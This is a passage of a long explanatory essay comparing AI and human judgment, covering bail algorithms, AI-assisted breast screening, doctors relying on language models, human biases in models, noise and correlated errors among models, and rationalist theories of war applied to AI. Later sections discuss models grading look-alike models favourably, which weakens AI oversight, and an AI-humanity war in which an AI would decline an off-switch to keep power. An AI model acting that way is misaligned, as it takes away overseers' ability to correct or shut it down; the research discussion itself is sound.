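
### Why the court results differ

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm and the judges at the same jailing rate, whereas the Wisconsin score had no such constraint and was stricter than the judge. A score can rank defendants well by risk and still make many errors if its formula recommends bail too readily. The Wisconsin result is evidence against that score with that formula, but not necessarily against an algorithm trained on local cases and held to the judge's bail rate.

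Whether an algorithm is too strict depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with a crime that bail would have prevented. Suppose an algorithm sets cash bail for 100 more people than a judge would, and 20 of them would otherwise have committed a crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the algorithm is worse than the judge, because it adds 80 needless bails and prevents only 20 crimes. If a crime is five times as bad as a needless bail, the algorithm is better, because preventing 20 crimes outweighs up to 100 needless bails. Legislators or judges should choose the weights, because data on defendants can't determine how bad each error is.

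Judges also hear lawyers' arguments and see defendants in person, which gives them information the file doesn't record. In Angelova and colleagues' study, this information did not improve most judges' predictions. It may have improved the Wisconsin judge's, or that judge may simply have been closer to the right level of strictness. Dressel and Farid's participants had less information than a judge, since they never met the defendants.

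The last difference is that the New York figures come from a simulation in which courts follow the algorithm every time and nothing else changes, while the Wisconsin figures come from real hearings. In Wisconsin, the judge rejected the algorithm's advice in about a quarter of the hearings where it was available. An algorithm could therefore produce large gains if it made the decisions but none if it only advised. The evidence for such gains in bail decisions is still a simulation, because no algorithm in these studies decided whether a defendant was released.

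### Breast screening in Sweden

Medical researchers have run much larger trials. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to this method or to one that used AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

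*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. A better test is how many cancers screening misses. Doctors call a cancer that appears after a clear mammogram and before the next screening an *interval cancer*.

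Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, and they succeeded, because the upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of all cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers that women were treated for.

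In MASAI, the software mostly gave advice, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the software could not give anyone the all-clear. It decided only whether a second radiologist would look, which could matter for the cancers that are hardest to see. In the study comparing software versions, the version that MASAI used gave its top score to only 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the others. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to no more of the interval cancers.

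Ordinary screening programmes have had similar results, although without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark when radiologists used AI, while the number of women called back for more tests fell by about 20 percent. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the share of women called back hardly differed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cautions that such improvements depend on the software and where it fits into the screening process.

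### Letting the software give the all-clear

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further by letting software classify low-risk mammograms as normal without any radiologist seeing them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose mammograms went through this process in parallel with the usual reading by two radiologists.

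Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial in which using AI reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women called back from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. In total, that is roughly 30 more cancers found and 220 more women called back. The increase in recalls was too large to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than usual screening.

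The extra cancers came from mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help, because the software can only miss cancers in the mammograms it clears by itself. That help found more cancers than the software missed when working alone, so the higher total doesn't show that letting it clear mammograms was harmless. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations that gives an idea of the loss. Software could have removed about 70 percent of the human reading, but it would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. A programme might accept that loss if radiologists used the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere, but it would have to check that they did.

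The women in the Spanish trial still had the protection of the usual reading, but a system called IDx-DR works without a specialist. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the American medicines regulator, the FDA, authorised it in 2018. Sánchez reports that in its main trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not. If 200 of every 1,000 people tested had the disease, the system would miss about 26 of them and needlessly refer about 74 others to a specialist.

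The 74 would soon learn from the specialist that they were healthy. The 26 would go home with a false all-clear that nobody would correct until their next test or until their sight got worse. The system has unsupervised authority when it gives an all-clear. The trial compared the system with a reference diagnosis and with targets agreed in advance, not with eye doctors doing the same screening, so it doesn't show whether the system makes fewer errors than they do. That comparison matters less for a patient who would otherwise have no eye test.

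### Doctors and language models

Language models can work on problems that are much less tidy than a scan. In an early trial, from 2024, 50 American physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, then a leading model. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the physicians with GPT-4 did not work significantly faster. GPT-4 scored 92 percent by itself. A supporter of replacing physicians would hope for this result, because the physicians gained almost nothing from using a model that outscored them. But the written cases made the model's task easier, because someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts.

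In newer trials, doctors have gained more from the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who were right in 70.8 percent of cases unaided and 82.6 percent with a model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 65 percent of consultations without AI and 75 percent with it.

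The 46 physicians also showed that advice can do harm. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent of the time with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they rejected its answer 92 percent of the time without a citation and 35 percent of the time with one. At these rates, when a physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, citations improve the physician's final answers on average only if the model is right in more than 57 percent of such cases. The citations might not account for the whole effect, because the questions with citations may have differed in other ways.

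*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent called PULSE with physicians and also tested it as an aid to them. The physicians, who ranged from trainees to senior specialists, became less accurate as diseases became rarer, while PULSE did not. Working with PULSE helped them correct their first impressions, but it also led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge as a safeguard needs to know how often that doctor catches the machine's mistakes.

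Long use of AI may also weaken the safeguard. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. This fits Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use, but it is a single before-and-after study, and something else may have changed in the meantime.

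Newer trials also mostly test models as advisers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care assisted by a model with usual care. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared participants, including kidney specialists, who had a model's feedback with those who did not. When a model answers written cases by itself, as GPT-4 did, its score measures the machine alone, but no patient receives treatment based on its answers.

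### What a trial of a machine that decides alone would need

To test how well a machine decides on its own, researchers would have to assign cases at random to the machine or to the people it would replace, and let the machine's decisions take effect. The people should work as they normally do. In Sweden, for example, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so the fair comparison for software reading alone is two radiologists.

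To compare an algorithm with a human expert, researchers need to find out who was right without relying on either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2 percent of 102,059 online consultations. They had already seen the list, so their agreement is poor evidence that the AI was correct. In cancer screening, interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) provide an independent check, but researchers have to wait about two years for the data.

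Even MASAI was small for a trial of rare harms. It met its standard partly because the AI group had fewer interval cancers. If the rates in the two groups had been equal, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.3, too high to rule out a 20 percent increase. A trial would need more than 500,000 women to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out that increase when the true rates are equal.

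Researchers could reduce the risk to patients by starting as the Spanish trial did, with radiologists still reading every mammogram alongside the software. If the software missed few cancers, they could then let it clear a random half of the lowest-risk mammograms alone, stopping the trial if missed cancers reached a set limit. This second stage is needed to show how radiologists' skills or habits change once the software takes over the easy cases.

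A court could randomly assign defendants to a judge or an algorithm and compare the two using the Wisconsin arithmetic. It would have to set the algorithm's jailing rate beforehand, so that a difference in strictness wasn't mistaken for a difference in skill. It would also have to decide how many needless jailings are as bad as one crime. Defendants would need a quick appeal to a judge, and the court would have to count the appeals and reversals, because an algorithm whose decisions a judge can undo the same day has much less unsupervised authority than one whose decisions stand until trial.

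Either trial would need several sites and would have to continue after the first results. Sánchez cites a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the system when outside researchers tested how well it distinguished patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. It scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospitals had not noticed this poor performance in routine use.

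## Whether machines make the same mistakes as people

Suppose a radiologist and a screening program each miss 5 cancers in 100. If they miss the same five, having both read every scan finds no more cancers than having one read them. If their misses are unrelated, each will catch nearly all the cancers the other misses. A hospital can't determine which is the case from error rates alone, because they measure how often people and machines fail but not which cases they fail on.

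The carry-over argument implies that people and machines make overlapping mistakes, so anyone who knows where people go wrong should be able to predict where machines will. The opposing view implies that human errors are a poor guide to machine errors. Researchers have seldom tested these views by giving people and machines the same cases and comparing their mistakes one by one. Most of the evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from psychology experiments adapted for language models.

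### Human biases in language models

A newsvendor must decide how many papers to buy in the morning, and any left in the evening are worthless. Researchers have long used this problem to study judgment because they can calculate the best order, and people tend to miss it. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave a version of it to three language models. Each unit sells for 12 francs, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Average profit is highest when the chance that demand won't exceed the order equals (price − cost) / price. If a unit costs 3 francs, that chance is 9/12, so the best order is 225. If it costs 9 francs, the chance is 3/12, so the best order is 75.

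The models played 15 rounds and were shown the demand and their profit after each one. The human figures come from an experiment Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

| Average order | Unit costs 3 francs | Unit costs 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

Both people and models ordered too little when units were cheap and too much when they were expensive. At the higher cost, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many, compared with 59 for people, but at the lower cost it came slightly closer than people to the best order. When the cost rose, people cut their average order by 43 units, GPT-4 cut its order by only 7, and LLaMA-8B, the smallest model, increased its order.

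When the cost is 9 francs, the best order earns about 114 francs a round on average. People's average order earns about 45 francs, and GPT-4's loses about 85. Someone who knew the human record would have predicted the direction of GPT-4's error but not the loss.

Liu and colleagues report that supplying the formula did not remove the bias. The size of the bias depended on the pattern of demand. With one skewed distribution, GPT-4o's orders were within 4 units of the best order at both costs. But the best orders in that case were 165 and 135, so a tendency to order near the middle led to little error.

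Another well-known human bias is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models for it by asking about each situation in two ways. In one example, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will act only if the driver agrees, and the question is whether to agree. In the second, the friend will act unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to object. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Answering no to both shows a preference for inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

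Thirteen models answered no both times in 6 to 55 percent of 218 such pairs. These rates are higher than a user would normally see, because Lee and colleagues selected situations on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The eight models in the main test averaged 30 percent on the selected pairs and about 17 percent on a random sample. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 11 percent for one with 70 billion.

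Among the newer models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered no both times in 18 percent of pairs, GLM-4.6 in 25 percent and Grok 4.3 in 12 percent. Grok also answered yes both times in 15 percent, so its inconsistency wasn't biased towards inaction and may be sensitivity to wording. Claude almost never answered yes both times, so omission bias better describes its errors.

Nobody gave these 218 pairs to people. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models showed a stronger omission bias than people, but that study used only 13 pairs.

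The same error can also respond differently to correction in machines than in people. Psychologists devised a technique for correcting people's social judgments by having them consider the opposite of their first view. When Lee and colleagues had models argue against their first answer, the average rate of omission bias rose from 30 to 40 percent. Asking models to reason step by step before answering cut it to 14 percent, although the rate of answering yes both times rose from 6 to 14 percent. A model can therefore show the same bias as people for a different reason.

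### Copying a bias from a description of it

Models that make the same mistakes as people may be copying what they read about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. For example, a person who refuses a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 gives up an average gain of 50 cents. Loss aversion is usually measured as a ratio, where 1 means equal weight and 2 means a loss counts double.

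Psychologists disagree about how strong this bias is in people. One review of 150 studies put the average ratio at 1.96. A re-analysis that Yechiam co-wrote put it at 1.07 for a subset of the experiments, in which the possible gains and losses were equal.

GPT-4o's loss-aversion ratio was 1.09 without either abstract. It rose to 1.79 when the model was given the abstract of the review, even though the review presents loss aversion as a bias, and was 1.04 with the abstract of the re-analysis. Qwen2.5-72B moved in the same direction but less, to 1.17 with the review and 1.05 with the re-analysis. Without the abstracts, GPT-4o was much less loss-averse than people are according to the review, so a manager who expected it to behave like a typical person would have been wrong unless it had first been given the review's abstract.

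The prompt told the models to answer using only the text provided, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction. But Yechiam and Tarabeih describe no such instruction in another experiment, where the models read about invented participants who were either loss-averse or drawn to gambles. The models leaned the same way as the participants, and it made almost no difference whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

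The models also copied choices that revealed no preference. They read that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose the larger sum, so this is not evidence of which currency people like. The models still favoured Tenits when they chose for themselves, though less often when choosing Tenits would have halved their average winnings.

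Some of the largest biases in models may have little to do with human judgment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that misleading cues, such as an irrelevant high number, moved three models' probability estimates by only 3 to 8 percentage points. But on opinion questions the models picked the first option listed 77 to 79 percent of the time, against 37 percent expected by chance. They attribute this tendency to the way companies train models. The order of options also affects people's survey answers, so researchers would need to test people on the same questions to know whether the tendency is specific to machines.

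Prompts designed to counter bias greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made the errors in probability judgments slightly worse. Huang and colleagues also reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent by altering two models' internal activity while they ran, which an employer cannot do to a worker. In one case, though, this lowered a model's scores on tests of its other abilities by 19 percentage points.

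Evidence about newer models is limited. Apart from the omission study, these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and none included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The older results show that training on human writing can produce human biases, but they are poor evidence of how strong those biases are now.

### How much of the error is noise

Someone who knows about a bias can expect it to recur, but much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next, even on the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, measured how much of the error varies. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by making unpredictable mistakes, as in an industrial accident.

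They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into squared bias and variance, as in the earlier example of the insurance assessors. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. A score of 0 means a model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

Suppose two coding agents each write a program 30 times, and ten automatic checks test every attempt. Both agents fail 20 percent of the checks. Agent A always fails the same two, so its variance and its error-incoherence (the share of its error due to variance) are both 0. Agent B passes each check on 24 of the 30 attempts. For each check, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its total error is 0.20, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

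B's user can get a better program by running B several times and combining the results, but A would make the same mistakes each time. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

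The main tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent. Yet giving most of the models a larger reasoning budget made them slightly more consistent. Long reasoning may therefore sometimes be a sign that a run has gone wrong rather than the cause.

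The results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones. The second trend was noisy, and Llama 3 models did not show it on one of the two question sets. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

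A larger share of variance doesn't necessarily mean more erratic behaviour. If Agent B improved until it failed each check only 5 percent of the time, its variance would fall from 0.16 to about 0.05. It would be more accurate and more predictable, but its error-incoherence score would worsen from 0.8 to 0.95.

The paper also includes a survey, first published in 2023, that compares machines with people. Four participants listed 60 machine learning models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how far their behaviour served a consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. With so few participants, the survey is at most a record of impressions. People may also see more contradictions in a famous person or a government than in an ant because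 they know more about what the person or government has done.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They acknowledge, however, that their main tests had known right answers, and they believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing on such tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias, or consistent error, would come to dominate as models improve. Russell's coffee robot is an example, since it would disable a person every time doing so raised its score.

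The method can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurs in 30 runs could still happen up to about 10 percent of the time. A failure that occurred once would count as variance, however much harm it did.

These tests included no people, so they don't show whether models are noisier than people, and noise audits have found plenty of noise among human experts. Even if people and models were equally noisy, the noise would have different sources. A clerk's decisions vary with tiredness and mood, while a model's vary because it picks its words partly at random. Random errors in one can't predict random errors in the other, so the human record is useful only for errors that repeat and that people and models share.

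### Models that fail together

If one model's mistakes vary from run to run, several different models could check one another, but this is less safe if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

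Models may share more wrong answers than random choice would produce because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and still found more shared wrong answers than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the average was 0.17 for pairs of models whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models might reduce shared failure, but nobody has yet tested a team of models chosen this way. The measure combines failing on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer, so part of the excess may come from questions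 that are hard for everyone.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and also found that, after adjusting for accuracy, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Hard questions explained little of this trend. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute such favouritism to graders marking a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

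Shared errors can also leave some applicants rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Not all of the difference comes from shared errors, because employers who judged perfectly would also agree on which applicants were weakest.

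### How alike human errors are

These studies would be more informative if people had answered the same questions. The closest comparison comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It was about as high without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For people, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues.

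The gap between the human and model correlations may be smaller than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasters face the same outcome, so surprising events push their errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any false belief. The human range also comes from different questions, so a fair comparison would calculate the correlation in the same way for people and models on the same events.

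The community forecast on Metaculus, the website that supplied the questions, was much more accurate than any of the models. Its Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models (lower is better). Combining many people's forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel out. If the three models' errors are as alike as the correlations suggest, combining their forecasts would cancel out less of the error.

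### Three reviewers and one blind spot

Even a moderate overlap in reviewers' mistakes can make a system of checks ineffective. Suppose three reviewers examine every case, and each misses 5 percent of the serious problems. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same problem is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent.

If four of the five percentage points in each reviewer's miss rate come from a shared cause, such as a kind of document that none of them can read, all three miss those 4 percent of problems together. Each reviewer independently misses about 1 in 100 of the remaining problems, so all three rarely miss the same one. The three therefore fail together about 4 percent of the time, which is about 320 times as often as independent reviewers would.

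| Part of the 5 points with a shared cause | Correlation between two reviewers' misses | Problems that all three miss, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 13 |
| 1 point | 0.19 | about 1,010 |
| 4 points | 0.79 | about 4,000 |
| All 5 points | 1 | 5,000 |

The correlation of 0.19 is within Spiro's range for people, and 0.79 is close to the figures for models. Forecasting errors aren't the same as missed problems, so the table can't predict how a real panel would do. But it shows that the errors of people on a panel may be far from independent too. When three reviewers share only one point in five, they all fail together about 80 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

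Adding a fourth machine with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would miss the same 4,000 problems. Replacing one of the three machines with a person could help a great deal, even if the person is no more accurate, because the person may miss different problems. If the person also misses 5 percent of problems, but independently of the machines, the number that all three miss falls from about 4,000 to about 200.

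If the machines learned a blind spot from people, a person checking their answers may share it, and the check then loses most of its benefit. The person also has to judge the case before seeing the machines' answers, because those answers can influence the person's judgment. For example, physicians who accepted a model's wrong answers when it supplied citations were no longer making independent errors.

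### Scoring people and machines on the same cases

Settling the question would take a test that records where people and machines fail as well as how often. Researchers who compare image-recognition programs with people already have a suitable measure, called *error consistency*. Goel and colleagues explain that it compares how often two parties are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

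error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a clerk and a machine each decide 1,000 cases and get 900 right. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right in about 810 cases and both be wrong in about 10, so chance agreement is 82 percent. If they are instead both wrong in 40 cases, they are both right in 840, and observed agreement is 88 percent. Error consistency is then (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33. It would be 1 if they got the same 100 cases wrong.

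A score of 0.33 for the match between a clerk's errors and a machine's means little without the score for two clerks. If two clerks also score 0.33, a clerk's errors predict the machine's as well as they predict a colleague's, which would strongly support the carry-over argument for that task. If two clerks score 0.33 but a clerk and a machine score 0.02, the human record is almost no help in predicting where the machine will fail. Researchers would also need to run the machine several times, because a machine that fails on different cases each time can't closely match anyone's errors, or its own from an earlier run.

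Researchers who compare people and machines on tasks with more than two possible answers should also record which wrong answer each gave. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If a doctor mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and a machine mistakes it for a broken rib, the measure treats them as having made the same error.

Results so far are mixed. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues as an early sign that image-recognition programs trained on more data make mistakes more like people's. In forecasting, Spiro compared the topics on which models and people were most biased. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that models inherited human biases. For later questions the correlation was −0.28. Both figures come from only five topics,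 and the second from only 60 questions, so neither is reliable.

A high overlap would still leave the cause unknown, since people and machines may fail on the same cases simply because those cases are hard. To learn more, researchers could remove a suspected cause and test both again. In the benefits office, for example, they could replace the ambiguous date box with separate boxes for the day and the month, then retest the clerk and the machine. If both stopped making errors on those claims, the ambiguous box was a shared cause. If only the clerk improved, the machine was getting the same claims wrong for some other reason.

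## Whether machines placed in rivalry fight as people do

If anger or pride drives people to war, machines without those feelings might keep the peace where people would not. But calm machines may fight too if people go to war because of the situation they are in, and the machines are put in the same situation. The argument that human conflict is evidence about machines is much stronger in the second case, because machines and people would share the cause of war. Political scientists have worked out how a situation alone could start a war, and researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises.

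### Why rational rivals might fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) begins *Rationalist explanations for war* with the puzzle that wars are destructive and yet keep happening. Suppose two states, A and B, claim a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If they divide the territory so that A gets anything between 0.6 and 0.8, both do better than they would by fighting.

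Leaders may miss such a deal because they are angry or biased, or because other people will suffer the war's losses. Fearon asked whether leaders without these faults could also miss it, and found two main ways this could happen.

One reason states fight instead of making a deal is that a state may have secrets and a reason to lie about them. Suppose A believes it would win with a probability of 0.95, because B has hidden some of its weapons. After subtracting 0.1 for its losses, A expects 0.85 from a war. B knows that the true probability is 0.7 and won't concede more than 0.8, so they can't agree on a deal. In this example, a deal is impossible when A's estimate of its chances exceeds B's by more than 0.2, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. B could say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak B would say the same. It could show A the hidden weapons, but A might then find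 a way to counter them.

The other is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the territory yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and whoever wins a war keeps the yield from then on. B is arming quickly, so A would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year. A can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now. If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole yield of 1 this year. Next year B could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would leave A no more than 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

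Both states would be better off than in a war if B could bind itself to give A 0.4 next year. A would get 1.4 in total instead of 1.3, and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But nothing would force B to keep the promise once it was stronger. Neither state has misjudged anything.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, we can't predict whether two machines will fight just from knowing that they are in such a situation. Researchers would have to repeat the situation many times to find out how often they do.

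Fearon's model shows that states can go to war without anger. The calm robots that Arkin hopes for might treat civilians better during a war, but they would not remove these reasons for starting one. The model doesn't show how many real wars began this way, and human failings can make both problems worse. For example, a leader who overrates their own army might believe the 0.95 estimate even if B had no hidden weapons.

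### What more capable machines could change

Machines might be able to prove things about themselves that states can't. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Two AGIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. In the first example, the copies could report only that A's chance of winning is 0.7, so A would learn enough to make a deal without learning where B's weapons were.

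Sometimes rivals will reveal how strong they are simply because they can prove it. The strongest has a reason to do so, and those that stay silent look weaker. The next strongest then has a reason to do the same, and so on down to the weakest.

AGIs might also be able to make binding promises. Clifton suggests that two of them could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the second example, the successor would give A its 0.4 next year even if B no longer wanted to.

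Clifton leaves open the possibility that AGIs would fight. An AGI that made itself easy to inspect might develop more slowly, letting a rival overtake it. Machines may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they become able to inspect one another. And some may be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that use a lot of resources.

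The power to make binding commitments can cause a war. Suppose A commits to accepting no less than 75% of the territory, and B commits to accepting no less than 30%. Either demand alone would leave room for a deal, but together they add up to 105% of the territory, and neither side can back down. As a partial remedy, Clifton proposes that each side add a fallback commitment to try another round of bargaining if their first demands are incompatible.

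Training could also make machines more willing to fight. If developers keep the agents that beat their opponents by the widest margin, an agent that wins 3–0 ranks above one that wins 6–5, although it scores fewer points. Such training rewards an agent for hurting its rival even when doing so lowers its own score. A spiteful machine would count the other side's losses as a gain, so war would be less bad for it and it would prefer fewer deals to fighting.

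### A war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems with different goals and roughly human-level power. He leaves out vastly more powerful AI because it would have little reason to bargain. He expects both of Fearon's problems to be worse between people and AI than between states.

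States can estimate their chances of winning a war partly from earlier wars, but no AI has fought a war against humanity. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory, and humans and AIs might interpret the same evidence differently. Goldstein also thinks that some officials would see AI only as an obedient tool and put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent.

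The growth of AI would create a commitment problem. People would be in A's position in the second example, facing a rival that becomes stronger every year and perhaps improves in sudden jumps. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Some bargains would themselves also change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker afterwards, so it could not rely on people to keep what they had promised in return.

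Even enemies who can't avoid a war may be able to limit it, for example by sparing each other's cities. Goldstein points out that an AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have fewer obvious limits to agree on.

Clifton is more hopeful about bargaining than Goldstein, partly because he mainly considers conflicts between machines. People could perhaps inspect a copy of an AI, but a government can't give the AI a copy of its cabinet to inspect. Goldstein recommends measuring AI systems' abilities better, limiting their growth, and perhaps giving the systems territory or a role in democratic politics. His argument about the off-switch also counts against limiting growth, because an AI that accepted the limit would be giving up future power.

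### Language models in a simple game

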